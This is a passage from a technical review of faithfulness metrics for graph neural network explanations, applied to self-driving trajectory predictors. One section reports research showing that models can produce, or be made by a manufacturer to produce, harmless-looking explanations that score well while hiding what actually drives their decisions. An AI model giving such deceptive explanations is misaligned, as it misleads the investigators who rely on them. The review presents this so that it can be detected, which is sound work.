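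| p | 1/2 | 1/3 | Do not brake |
| p and k | 1 | 1/3 | Brake only after deletion |
| p and v | 0 | 0 | Do not brake |

Deleting the parked car's edge leaves two messages of 1, which average 1, and the car brakes. Silencing its message leaves a sum of 2 still divided by 3, so nothing changes. These results are consistent because the content of the parked car's message is irrelevant, but its presence dilutes the other two. An investigator who asks what the car would have done without the parked car there needs deletion, while silencing suits an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses the information an edge carries.

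Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two interventions always agree if every layer meets two conditions and the output depends only on the final node states:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined message. This is true of a sum but not of a mean, because the extra zero still counts in the division.
- The weight of each remaining message does not depend on which other edges exist.

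The proof goes layer by layer. Both interventions start from the same node features, and under these conditions they give every node the same combined message. The next layer therefore also starts from identical values, and so on to the output.

A GIN meets both conditions. A GCN and a GAT fail the second, since deleting a neighbour changes the weights of the others. When a layer sums weighted messages, the difference between deleting and silencing in the first layer is

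Σ (new weight − old weight) · message, taken over the surviving edges

In the attention example described earlier, deleting the parked car raises the weights of the other two from 0.2 to 0.5 each. The score is 1 after deletion and 0.4 after silencing. The whole difference, 0.3·1 + 0.3·1 = 0.6, comes from the edges that remain.

The same choice arises when building an explanation. GNNExplainer, as implemented in the widely used PyTorch Geometric library, applies its mask to messages after the model has calculated their weights, which amounts to partial silencing. A test that deletes edges therefore measures the effect of a different intervention from the one used to build the explanation.

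Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used Integrated Gradients to rank edges in two ways, one based on deletion and one on silencing, and evaluated each ranking both ways. In each evaluation, they removed the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges and added up the drops in the predicted class's score. They used nine datasets for classifying whole graphs, four of them artificial, with GIN, GCN and GATv2 models. For each dataset and model type, they trained 40 models, with two to five layers and ten random seeds, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model.

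The nine GIN combinations served as a control, and the two evaluations agreed to within rounding error, as the theory predicts. On one dataset of toxic compounds the models had learned too little to be worth explaining. That left eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations. These five show the range of results:

| Dataset and model | Lead of the deletion ranking when edges are deleted | Lead of the silencing ranking when messages are silenced | Sum |
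|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

A sum other than zero means that the gap between the two rankings depends on how the evaluator removes edges. The sum was reliably above zero in 10 of the 11 cases. In nine of those, each ranking won under its own intervention, so changing the evaluation changed the winner. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the silencing ranking won under both interventions. In the remaining case, BA-2Motifs, the result varied with the network's depth, from 0.43 for two layers to −0.92 for four.

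Other choices that papers often leave unstated also changed the outcome. The dependence appeared in nine cases when the measured output was the predicted class's lead over the other classes instead of its raw score, and in all 11 when both directions of an edge were removed together.

The evidence for GNNExplainer is weaker. Deletion and silencing gave the same GNNExplainer ranking different scores in seven of the 11 cases, but each version of the method did better under its own intervention in only four. Repeated runs often gave quite different rankings, and Di Mauro and colleagues call this part exploratory. In a side comparison with equal numbers of deleted edges, GNNExplainer changed more predictions than SubgraphX in seven of nine cases, whereas Yuan and colleagues found the opposite order. This may be partly because SubgraphX has to choose connected nodes, while GNNExplainer can pick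 scattered edges.

XHGP and the transformer predictors use attention, so they fail the second condition too. The size of the effect for them is still unknown, because the study included no traffic data and its three GATv2 cases were all molecules. The study also doesn't show that either intervention is better, or that a larger drop means a better explanation.

### High scores for explanations that explain nothing

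*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that existing faithfulness metrics are not interchangeable, since an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. In the averaging example, {k} has the highest possible decision-based Fidelity+ if the evaluator deletes the edge and the lowest if she silences the message. A paper that reports only one of these scores could call the explanation perfect or worthless, depending on which it reports, even if its calculation is correct.

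An explanation can also pass several tests and still be wrong. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that many self-explaining models can be as accurate as the task allows while giving explanations unrelated to how they reach their answers. They also show that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect such explanations.

A hypothetical driving model shows how a faithfulness score can mislead. One module looks at the whole scene and picks a part of it, and a second module decides from that part alone. In training, the two could learn a code in which the first module picks the left lane segment if there is a pedestrian ahead and the right one otherwise, and the second brakes whenever it receives the left segment. The explanation for braking is then always a piece of empty road. Yet keeping only that piece reproduces the decision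 exactly, so Fidelity− is a perfect 0. The score correctly indicates that the second module needs nothing else, but it doesn't show that the pedestrian determined which segment the first module picked.

According to Azzolin and colleagues, such explanations can arise naturally in training, and an attacker can also plant them to hide that a model uses sensitive attributes. Planted explanations matter for crash investigations because a manufacturer could in principle supply a model whose explanations always look harmless and score well. Azzolin and colleagues propose a new metric that they say reliably marks these explanations as unfaithful, though an investigator would still want someone other than the manufacturer to run it.

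Running a self-explaining model again on its own explanation is also an imperfect check of faithfulness. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the second run can give a different explanation, because masking some edges changes the messages around the others. On BA-2Motifs, mainly the scores of unimportant edges changed, so a change between runs doesn't by itself discredit the whole explanation.

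The generalisation score that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026, described earlier, deliberately uses distribution shift. It takes a GNN guided by the explanations and tests it on unfamiliar data. For molecules, they formed four groups by a property such as weight, trained on one group and tested on the other three. No model has to process graphs with parts removed, so the score avoids the problem that GInX-Eval and its successors try to fix.

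The method assumes that the decisive part of a graph determines the label in the same way everywhere, which is reasonable for chemistry but doubtful for traffic. If drivers in one city stop for pedestrians waiting at the kerb and drivers in another don't, a model that relies on pedestrians may do badly in the second city even though pedestrians were the right explanation in the first. The score also rates an explainer over a whole dataset, so an investigator can't use it to judge whether the explanation of a single braking decision is faithful.

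### What a fidelity report should state

Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting with every fidelity score how the evaluator removed parts of the graph, which output was measured, for which class, and whether the evaluator removed single directed edges or larger units. When it's unclear from the question whether to delete or silence those parts, they advise doing both. For a trajectory predictor, the output might be the endpoint of the most probable path, and the natural unit is a road user with all of their edges. Removing a whole road user also leaves a scene that could exist, so it causes less distribution shift than removing scattered edges.

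Because the three remedies have problems, the report should also give the size of the explanations and say whether the scores come from the original model or a fine-tuned copy. It should include both Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, with their formulas, and the same scores for random selections of equal size. It should also show what happens when the lowest-ranked elements are removed, as in the test on house-and-grid graphs.

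A usable statement for Fidelity+ might read (with invented numbers): "In 1,000 scenes we deleted the two highest-ranked road users and all their edges, rebuilt the graph and ran the unchanged model. The endpoint of its most probable three-second path moved by 3.1 m on average, compared with 0.9 m when we deleted two random road users and 0.4 m when we deleted the two lowest-ranked." The 0.4 m is a rough measure of how much any removal disturbs the model. If it were also about 3 m, the 3.1 m would be no evidence that the explanation was faithful, because either the explainer had ranked the road users badly or the model could not cope with missing ones.

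## Are models that supply their own explanations more faithful?

Engineers have to test whether post-hoc explanations are faithful because the model never used them to make its prediction. In a self-explaining model, an extractor module selects part of the graph as the explanation, and a predictor module computes the output from that part. The two modules train together, so the predictor is trained on incomplete graphs and should be less affected by the distribution shift that distorts fidelity scores.

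A self-explaining model needs a constraint that stops its extractor from selecting the whole graph. Kakkad and colleagues distinguish models that limit the information reaching the predictor, such as GSAT, from models that impose a structure on the explanation, such as ProtGNN. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) makes a similar division.

### GSAT: dropping edges at random

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT). A GNN first runs on the whole graph. A small network then uses the numbers held by the two nodes of each edge to give that edge a probability p. In training, GSAT keeps each edge with its probability p, drops it otherwise, and runs the GNN again on what remains to make the prediction. The loss is

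L = −ln P(y | sampled graph) + β·Σ [p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

where y is the correct label, β sets the strength of the information limit, and r is normally 0.7. The bracket is 0 when p is 0.7, 0.36 when p is 1, and 1.20 when p is 0. An edge that doesn't help the prediction therefore settles near 0.7, and p rises towards 1 only if losing the edge would do enough harm. The edges with p close to 1 are the explanation.

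Suppose that, as in the braking example, either a pedestrian or a stopped vehicle is enough to make the predictor brake. If the pedestrian's edge and the vehicle's edge each have a p of 0.7, GSAT drops both in 9% of runs, and the car then fails to brake. Raising the pedestrian's p to 1 prevents all of these failures, which leaves no reason to raise the vehicle's. GSAT can therefore omit one of two sufficient reasons from its explanation, as GNNExplainer does.

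Miao and colleagues compared explanations with known answers. Their score is the probability, in per cent, that an edge from the known answer ranks above an edge from outside it, so 50 is chance:

| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutagenic molecules | Spurious-Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67 | 62 | 59 |
| PGExplainer | 85 | 61 | 72 |
| GraphMask | 93 | 62 | 67 |
| GSAT | 99 | 100 | 72 |
| GSAT, starting from a trained GIN | 97 | 98 | 84 |

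GSAT's explanations deteriorated most when Miao and colleagues replaced the random dropping with fixed weights, which fits the doubts about ordinary attention. Building in the explanations also had little effect on accuracy. On images of digits converted to graphs, GSAT classified 96.2% correctly, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary GIN.

The 84 in the last row is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears. In Spurious-Motif, the background of each graph also correlates with the label in the training data. The model with that score classified only 40% of the test graphs correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary GIN and about 33% for guessing among the three classes. A model that relied on the motifs in its explanations should have done much better. This model may have used the background, which still reaches the predictor through edges that the explanation leaves out.

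Miao and colleagues also prove that if one part of a graph determines the label, their ideal objective selects exactly that part. But the proof assumes that, apart from noise, the label also determines the part. Braking doesn't satisfy this assumption, because a car may brake for a pedestrian, a red light or a stopped vehicle.

### ProtGNN: comparing with examples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, built a model that classifies a graph by its resemblance to learned examples, called prototypes. A GNN condenses the whole graph into one list of numbers. The model measures the distance d between this list and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity:

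sim = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001)]

The similarity is 9.2 at a distance of 0, 0.69 at 1 and 0.11 at 3, so only close matches contribute much. A final layer scores each class with a weighted sum of the similarities. The experiments used five prototypes per class.

A prototype is a list of numbers that a person cannot interpret. Every 50 rounds of training, ProtGNN therefore replaces each prototype with the numbers that represent the closest subgraph it can find in the training data for the prototype's class. A driving version could explain braking by showing a recorded scene in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb. ProtGNN+, an extension of ProtGNN, also selects the part of the new graph that most resembles each prototype and bases the similarity on that part.

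Across 15 combinations of dataset and GNN type, ProtGNN's accuracy ranged from 4.8 percentage points below that of the original GNN to 9.0 points above it. Training ProtGNN took almost three times as long as training an ordinary GCN.

### Information from outside the explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that their explanations are always faithful to the model's decisions because they are part of the computation. If the predictor receives only the selected subgraph, nothing else can affect the output. But this holds only if the selected subgraph contains no information from the rest of the graph, and message passing spreads information between nodes.

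A self-explaining model can give an incomplete explanation if the nodes it selects carry information about nodes it leaves out, a problem called information leakage. Suppose a self-explaining version of XHGP runs one round of message passing on the full scene before it selects nodes. The node of a stopped vehicle then contains information about a pedestrian 5 m away. If the extractor selects only the vehicle and the predictor uses its updated features, the explanation omits the pedestrian, who may be why the car braked.

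GSAT avoids this leak because its predictor starts again from the original node features and passes messages only along the sampled edges. But its extractor has processed the whole graph, so the choice of edges can itself carry information about the rest of the scene to the predictor, as in the lane-segment code described earlier. The explanation shown to a person is also much smaller than the predictor's input. In a scene with 10 edges with p = 1 and 190 with p = 0.7, the predictor receives an average of 143 edges per training run, while the explanation lists 10.

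To check for leakage, an engineer can delete everything outside the explanation from the original scene, recompute the selected nodes' representations from their own features, and run the predictor. If the output changes, either the predictor was using something the explanation doesn't show or the reduced scene was too different from the scenes it was trained on. This test doesn't detect information that the extractor encodes in its choice of nodes. To detect that, the engineer has to delete a road user that the explanation leaves out and rerun the extractor and predictor. If the extractor selects a different piece of road and the output changes to driving on, that road user affected the original decision.

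### Tests against random subgraphs

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested ProtGNN and two other designs on four datasets. GISST selects edges with an attention layer and a penalty on size. PIGNN compares individual nodes with prototypes, and they tested two versions, PIGNN+P and PIGNN+T. They scored each explanation alongside a random subgraph of the same size. These five results show the range:

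| Model and dataset | Fidelity−, explanation | Fidelity−, random | Fidelity+, explanation | Fidelity+, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, molecules entering the brain | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GISST, molecules entering the brain | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| ProtGNN, mutagenic molecules | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| GISST, BA-2Motifs | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2Motifs | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

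PIGNN+P gave the most faithful explanations for the brain molecules, but its explanations for BA-2Motifs were unfaithful. Keeping only the explanation usually changed the prediction, and removing it almost never did, even though the model classified every test graph correctly.

The explanations beat random subgraphs on Fidelity− in 11 of the 14 published combinations of model and dataset, but on Fidelity+ in only 7, and many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Christiansen and colleagues left out ProtGNN on the two artificial datasets because its accuracy there was only 51% and 64%. On mutagenic molecules, ProtGNN had a seemingly perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but so did the random subgraphs.

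Christiansen and colleagues suggest that a prototype model's explanation may be faithful to its prototypes but lose that faithfulness when translated into nodes and edges. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) doubt that even the prototypes explain much. They masked the prototypes that ProtGNN and a similar model, PGIB, treated as most important for a class, and report that these did not faithfully explain how the models recognise that class. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing model, and redundancy among the prototypes could account for part of the result, but an engineer still shouldn't read a set of prototypes as the model's general rule for braking.

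Newer measurements of Fidelity− look much better. Tai and colleagues report 0% for GSAT on BA-2Motifs and 1.8% on molecules with benzene rings. But GSAT's explanations on BA-2Motifs covered 74% of the graph by their measure of size, which makes a low Fidelity− easy to achieve. They didn't report Fidelity+.

### The smallest explanation and the guaranteed one

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, examined what these models would show if their training worked perfectly. They compare two kinds of explanation:

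- A trivial explanation is the smallest part of the graph on which the model gives its original output.
- A prime implicant explanation is a part that guarantees the output. Adding back anything else from the graph, in any combination, never changes the output, and no smaller piece of the explanation has this property.

If a model is perfectly accurate and its extractor makes clear-cut choices, the losses of GSAT and GISST are provably lowest exactly when the explanations are trivial.

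For example, suppose three cars are so close together that each has an edge to the other two. Model A reports an interaction if the graph has at least one edge. Model B does so only if every car has an edge.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial explanation | One edge | One edge |
| Prime implicant explanation | One edge | Two edges |

One edge and its two cars are enough for both models to report an interaction. But adding back the third car without its edges changes model B's output, so guaranteeing that output requires two edges, which together reach all three cars. An engineer who sees only trivial explanations of reported interactions cannot tell the two models apart.

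Trivial and prime implicant explanations coincide when the model only checks whether some pattern exists and finds it. In the braking example, the pedestrian alone is both kinds of explanation, because nothing else in the scene can cancel her effect. Benchmarks with planted motifs also only require finding a pattern, so they may make self-explaining models look better than they are. Many traffic rules require more than this, such as the rule that a vehicle may enter a junction only if every approaching vehicle is giving way.

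Guaranteed explanations can be very large. With 100 cars, a guaranteed explanation for model B needs at least 50 edges, since each edge reaches only two cars. They can also be intractable to find, because checking a single candidate generally requires running the model on every combination of the remaining elements. If 20 elements lie outside the explanation, the check takes about a million runs, or almost three hours at 10 milliseconds each, and every further element doubles the time.

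An explanation that guarantees a model's output can still omit reasons for it. Any one of the three edges guarantees model A's output, but removing that edge changes nothing while the other two remain, so its Fidelity+ is 0. An explanation that includes everything that could have produced the output has to contain all three edges, which is the whole graph.

### A second channel for simple facts

Some facts are hard to express as a subgraph. If a model reacts when there are more than ten vehicles, any eleven of them could serve as the explanation. Azzolin and colleagues therefore added a second channel to self-explaining GNNs. This channel sums the node features over the whole graph and applies a simple weighted rule that a person can read. A small network learns how to combine the rule's output with that of the subgraph channel.

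In one test, a graph belonged to the positive class if it had at least two red nodes and a closed loop. A self-explaining model called SMGNN was 95% accurate alone and 100% accurate when combined with a rule channel. Switching off either channel reduced the combined model's accuracy to 50%, so it used both. On two sets of graphs unlike the training data, adding the rule channel raised accuracy from 55% to 93% and from 75% to 98%.

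The extra channel did not always improve accuracy. When the label depended only on a planted motif, the channel raised SMGNN's accuracy from 65% to 82% on one unfamiliar set but lowered it from 62% to 43% on another. On five real datasets, accuracy changed by at most two points. Azzolin and colleagues also report that the subgraph explanations became more focused and better reflected what the subgraph channel used.

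### A second run gives a different explanation

As described earlier, a self-explaining model can select different edges when it receives its own explanation as input. Tai and colleagues call this self-inconsistency. It mainly affects unimportant edges, and they suggest this is because the model identifies important edges from the features of the two nodes they connect, but scores many other edges mainly from their surroundings, which the explanation alters.

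Tai and colleagues found some support for this idea by varying SMGNN's size penalty on BA-2Motifs. The scores of important edges depended little on the surrounding edges under a light penalty but strongly under the heaviest one, which also reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 81%. Forcing a model to give very short explanations can therefore make both its explanations and its predictions worse.

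Their remedy, self-denoising, runs the extractor twice and lowers the scores of edges that changed:

new score = max(0, (1 − η·|m₁ − m₂|)·m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the scores from the two runs, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.9 and then 0.4 drops to 0.45, while an edge that scores 0.8 both times stays at 0.8 and now ranks higher.

The corrected explanations matched the known answers better in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. The correction added 4% to 6% to the computation, compared with about 400% for an alternative that trains several models and looks for edges on which they disagree. The effect on Fidelity− was mixed. For the GAT, it improved from 2.1% to 1.2% on benzene molecules but worsened from 0.4% to 1.2% on mutagenic ones.

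Better agreement with a known answer doesn't make an explanation more faithful. Self-denoising also changes the scores after the predictor has used them, so the scores shown as the explanation are no longer exactly the ones the predictor used. Tai and colleagues offer an optional step that feeds the corrected graph to the predictor and retrains its final part for ten rounds. The model then predicts from the corrected scores, but it is a slightly different model, which a manufacturer would have to test again.

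### The case for interpretable models

A 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin motivated much of this work. She urged developers to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, she argues that a post-hoc explanation can inaccurately or incompletely describe how the original model reached its output. The poor results of many post-hoc explainers support this argument.

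GSAT and ProtGNN only partly follow Rudin's advice. An engineer can see which edges or prototypes they selected, but the selection still comes from a GNN whose weights she cannot interpret. So their failures count against the claim that self-explaining GNNs are faithful by design, but much less against Rudin's argument. The rule channel is closer to what Rudin recommends. In a test where the model had to determine whether red or blue nodes were more common, it used only that channel, and Azzolin and colleagues could read the correct rule from its weights. But a rule that only adds up features would be too simple for traffic, because it ignores which pedestrian is in front of which car.

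Self-explaining models have a practical advantage for crash investigation. The model produces its explanation along with the decision, so the car can record it with little extra computation, and the manufacturer cannot later choose whichever post-hoc method gives the most convenient result. The recorder would still have to store the full scene, because an investigator with only the selected edges could not check for leakage. A manufacturer that already has a trained predictor can start GSAT training from it, but this changes the weights, so the new explanations would not apply to cars still running the old version.

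## What have explanations shown about models that predict traffic?

Most results so far come from molecules and artificial graphs. Only a few studies have examined trajectory predictors trained on recorded traffic, and several of them found that the forecasts depend on road users who should not affect them. These studies mostly measure accuracy as minADE, the average distance in metres between the true path and the best of several predicted paths, so one good path gives a low minADE even if the others are terrible.

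### Testing the explanations of XHGP

XHGP, the graph-based predictor described at the start, is about as accurate as PGP, the model that Carrasco Limeros and colleagues developed it from. Its minADE over five paths is 1.27 m, compared with 1.28 m for PGP, so representing the whole scene as a graph did not reduce accuracy.

They explained the most probable path in each scene once with GNNExplainer and once with the model's own attention weights. Each explanation consisted of the elements that scored at least 0.8. A forecast counted as unchanged if it stayed within 2 m of the original.

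| Score | GNNExplainer | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Fidelity− | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Sparsity | 0.81 | 0.64 |

A Fidelity− of 0.97 means that the edges GNNExplainer selected reproduced the forecast on their own in only 3% of cases, compared with 4% for attention. GNNExplainer looks for a subgraph that preserves the prediction, so by this measure it failed at its main task. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues note that the two methods score similarly and that GNNExplainer selects fewer elements, but they don't comment on the 97% failure rate.

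The threshold may partly explain this result. GNNExplainer trains a mask of partial weights, but the test replaces it with a mask that either keeps or deletes each edge. If 60 lane edges each have a weight of 0.6, the trained mask passes on more than half of every message and the forecast may hardly change, but a threshold of 0.8 deletes all 60. The study reports results for only one threshold, so it doesn't show how much this matters.

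The threshold is also awkward for attention. XHGP's attention weights add up to 1 within each edge type, so if a lane segment receives only one message of a type, that message gets a weight of 1 whatever it contributes. A high threshold favours such edges. (The study combines these weights with the weights of the edge types, which could soften the effect.)

Distribution shift is another likely cause, since the selected edges leave out most of the lanes and XHGP was not trained on such scenes. The 2 m limit is also fairly strict for a six-second forecast. A car at 36 km/h covers 60 m in that time, so a 4% change in its predicted speed moves the end of the path by 2.4 m. If two paths are almost equally probable, a small change can also reverse their ranking.

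An unsuitable formula is a less likely explanation. In a 2022 preprint, Carrasco Limeros and colleagues defined both scores by whether the two forecasts are exactly equal, and almost any change to the input would make them differ. But if the formula were the cause, Fidelity+ would also be close to 1, and it is about 0.5.

In the four tests, removing more of the graph changed more forecasts, whether or not the removed part was supposed to be important. Removing 19%, 36%, 64% and 81% of the graph changed 47%, 57%, 96% and 97% of the forecasts, respectively. Removing randomly chosen edges might give similar figures, but the study did not test this. Attention's higher Fidelity+ therefore doesn't show that it was better at finding important edges, because it also selected almost twice as many edges.

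### What XHGP relies on

Across the validation scenes, GNNExplainer and attention identified lanes as the most influential nodes, and edges between vehicles and from pedestrians to vehicles as the most influential edges. At one T-junction, the forecast of a right turn depended most on the pedestrians crossing the road. The surrounding cars became more important for the less probable forecast of driving straight on. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues consider this consistent with how people drive.

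They also found that the model focused strongly on vehicles and pedestrians that stood along the edge of the road and took no part in the manoeuvre. They suggest that the model uses people on the pavement to infer where the road ends, because XHGP's map contains the centre lines of lanes but not their boundaries. This is a hypothesis that still needs testing, because the fidelity scores were poor.

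Changing the scene gives more direct evidence. In one scene, researchers rerouted a bicycle across the focal car's path and removed the vehicle ahead. In seven of the ten predicted paths, the car slowed sharply to let the bicycle pass, and in the other three it turned right. When they left the vehicle ahead in place, the car tended to follow it and was less cautious. In a second scene, they placed a stopped vehicle in front of the car. The car now turned right in most paths and continued straight at a much lower speed in the most probable one, but it left the road in one improbable path. In a third scene, they added a vehicle to a roundabout. The car slowed down in the most probable path, although it seemed to try to overtake in a few improbable ones.

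These tests show that XHGP can respond sensibly to other road users. They cover only three hand-picked scenes, so they don't show how often it does. For that, the study removed growing shares of the lanes or of the information about other road users from the whole dataset:

| Share kept | minADE with lanes removed | minADE with other road users removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 1.30 |
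| 50% | 2.11 | 1.34 |
| 20% | 2.49 | 1.38 |
| 0% | 2.72 | 1.38 |

Removing all lanes more than doubled the error, while removing all other road users raised it by only 9%. The two columns are not quite comparable at intermediate levels of removal, because the study hid random moments of the road users' movement instead of whole road users.

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues suggest that a car's own past and the road layout are enough to predict most paths, and that nuScenes contains too few scenes where interactions are crucial. The choice of minADE probably also contributes, because it ignores the probabilities a model assigns to its paths. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian, and the model gives stopping a probability of 80% when the pedestrian is in its input and 10% when she is removed. If its five paths include the same stop both times, minADE is the same, but a planner that acts on the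 most probable path would make a serious mistake in the second case.

The small effect of other road users is consistent with GNNExplainer's ranking of their edges, because a road user can change a forecast without making it more accurate. GNNExplainer measures influence on the forecast, while the table measures improvement in its accuracy.

### Do predictors use other road users at all?

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) found an even weaker effect in older models. They used Shapley values to divide a model's accuracy, rather than its output, among its inputs. They left out a neighbour by cutting its edge to the target, the road user whose path the model predicts. They left out the target's own past by replacing it with that of someone standing still. They recorded the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, then averaged these values over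 all scenes.

One study tested two graph-based models, Social-STGCNN and Trajectron++, and PECNet, which combines information about neighbours through attention. On two datasets dominated by pedestrians and on nuScenes, the target's own past motion contributed most to the predictions, and even the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing. A random road user copied in from another time or place scored about the same as the real neighbours. On nuScenes, the minADE of Trajectron++ was 0.49 both with and without neighbours.

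The result was different for basketball. When Trajectron++ was trained on recorded NBA games, removing the other players and the ball raised its error by 36%. In a modified version with a separate edge for each neighbour, the increase was 57%. The architecture can therefore learn interactions, and the more likely problem is that interactions in the walking and driving data did little to improve its predictions.

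Makansi and colleagues caution that a neighbour with a low value may still have influenced the real person, because the model may have failed to learn that influence. But if a recording clearly shows a car braking for a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's value is zero, the model has missed the pedestrian's influence.

### Deleting road users that people consider irrelevant

To check whether models respond to the right road users, researchers need to know which ones those are. For *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had people label them in the validation part of the Waymo dataset. Five people watched each 20-second recording and marked every road user who might influence the automated car. A road user counted as causal if at least one person marked it. Only 13% of road users met even this generous standard.

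They preferred human labels to an automatic test partly because removing one road user at a time can miss joint causes. Their example is two pedestrians who both block the car, the same problem as the two reasons to brake.

Deleting the non-causal road users should leave a good forecast unchanged. Roelofs and colleagues tested this on two transformers, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, and on MultiPath++, which uses a recurrent network. On average, the minADE in a scene changed by 0.07 to 0.23 m, depending on the model, or 25% to 38% of the original error. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by up to 8 m.

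This is hard to see in the overall average. For MultiPath++, minADE rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because better forecasts in 43% of scenes offset most of the increases in error elsewhere.

However, the models responded more strongly to causal road users. Averaged over the models, deleting them changed the error by 0.145 m, compared with 0.051 m for deleting an equal number of randomly chosen non-causal ones. Deleting all non-causal road users changed the error by 0.131 m, but this removes 87% of the people and vehicles in a typical scene, so some of the change may come from distribution shift, as Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge.

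They also suggest that the models use other road users to infer where the road is, even though the input includes a detailed map. In some scenes, the forecasts no longer followed the road layout once the non-causal road users were removed. XHGP appeared to use people on the pavement in a similar way, but its map lacked road boundaries.

The labels have limits. Of the road users labelled as causal, 24% were marked by only one of the five labellers. For a vehicle in a queue, labellers were instructed to mark only the car directly in front. A careful driver also watches the brake lights of cars further ahead, so a model that responds to those cars would appear to rely on irrelevant ones.

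The test led to an improvement in one version of MultiPath++. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users during training, with a probability of 10%, the model's error fell from 0.900 to 0.819 m, and its sensitivity to the deletion of non-causal road users fell from 0.226 to 0.183 m.

### Helpful and harmful road users

Like Makansi and colleagues, Jost and colleagues used Shapley values to divide a forecast's accuracy among individual road users, but they studied five newer models. Four are transformers: QEANet and LAformer, trained on nuScenes, and MTR and EDA, trained on a fifth of the Waymo data. The other model, BeTop, forecasts two interacting road users jointly. The study's main measure of accuracy was the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is high when the model gave the true path a low probability. Jost and colleagues call road users who improve the forecast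 "Super Agents" and those who make it worse "Confounding Agents".

The insertion test starts with a scene that contains only the target and adds the other agents one at a time, from the most helpful to the most harmful. For QEANet, the error first fell and then rose again, so the model did best with only part of the scene. The table gives minADE at the start, at the best point, and at the end, with the two GNNs for comparison. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different data and numbers of paths.

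| Model | Type | Data | No other road users | Only helpful ones | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | GNN | nuScenes | 0.49 | – | 0.49 |
| XHGP | GNN | nuScenes | 1.38 | – | 1.27 |
| QEANet | Transformer | nuScenes | 1.317 | 1.106 | 1.203 |
| LAformer | Transformer | nuScenes | 1.913 | 1.560 | 1.604 |
| MTR | Transformer | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA | Transformer | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
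| BeTop | Joint predictor | Waymo | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

Jost and colleagues' statement that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out describes QEANet fairly well but MTR and EDA poorly. In QEANet, the harmful contributions undid almost half of the possible gain in minADE and two-thirds of the gain in NLL. In MTR and EDA, they undid only about 3% of the gain in minADE, and including all road users reduced the error by a fifth or more. The models trained on Waymo data make more use of other road users than most of those trained on nuScenes. The table cannot show whether this is due to the data or the architecture, because both GNNs were trained on nuScenes.

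The dip in the insertion curve also comes partly from the test itself, which uses the true path to decide which road users were helpful. Suppose ten road users each push the forecast 0.1 m towards or away from the true path at random. In a typical scene, about five push it the right way, and keeping only those five improves the forecast by 0.5 m, although none of them carries useful information. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that Super Agents can only be identified afterwards, so a car could not use this selection on the road.

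They then checked whether the same road users were helpful when QEANet was rerun or retrained. One trained QEANet, run five times with different random draws, almost always gave the same answer. But five QEANet models trained from different random seeds agreed on who was helpful about as often as chance would predict. If each model had an even chance of finding a road user helpful, all five would agree in 1 out of 16 cases.

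This fits the idea that many of the contributions are noise from training. But the comparison uses only the sign of each value, so a parked car 60 m away that scores +0.01 in one model and −0.01 in another counts as much as opposite signs for the car directly ahead.

The same problem affects Jost and colleagues' comparison with the causal labels. Across five training runs of MTR, causal road users were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. Non-causal road users matched chance. Jost and colleagues conclude that the model does not prioritise relevant road users. But in their removal test, deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 62%, while deleting the non-causal ones changed it by 13%. For EDA, the figures were 73% and 17%. Both models therefore depend much more on the road users that people marked as causal, even if they don't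 always use them well.

### Filtering out irrelevant information

Jost and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of irrelevant road users with a conditional information bottleneck. This is an added module that compresses the model's information about surrounding road users, taking into account what the target is doing. It minimises

−I(Y; T | X₂) + β·I(X₁; T | X₂)

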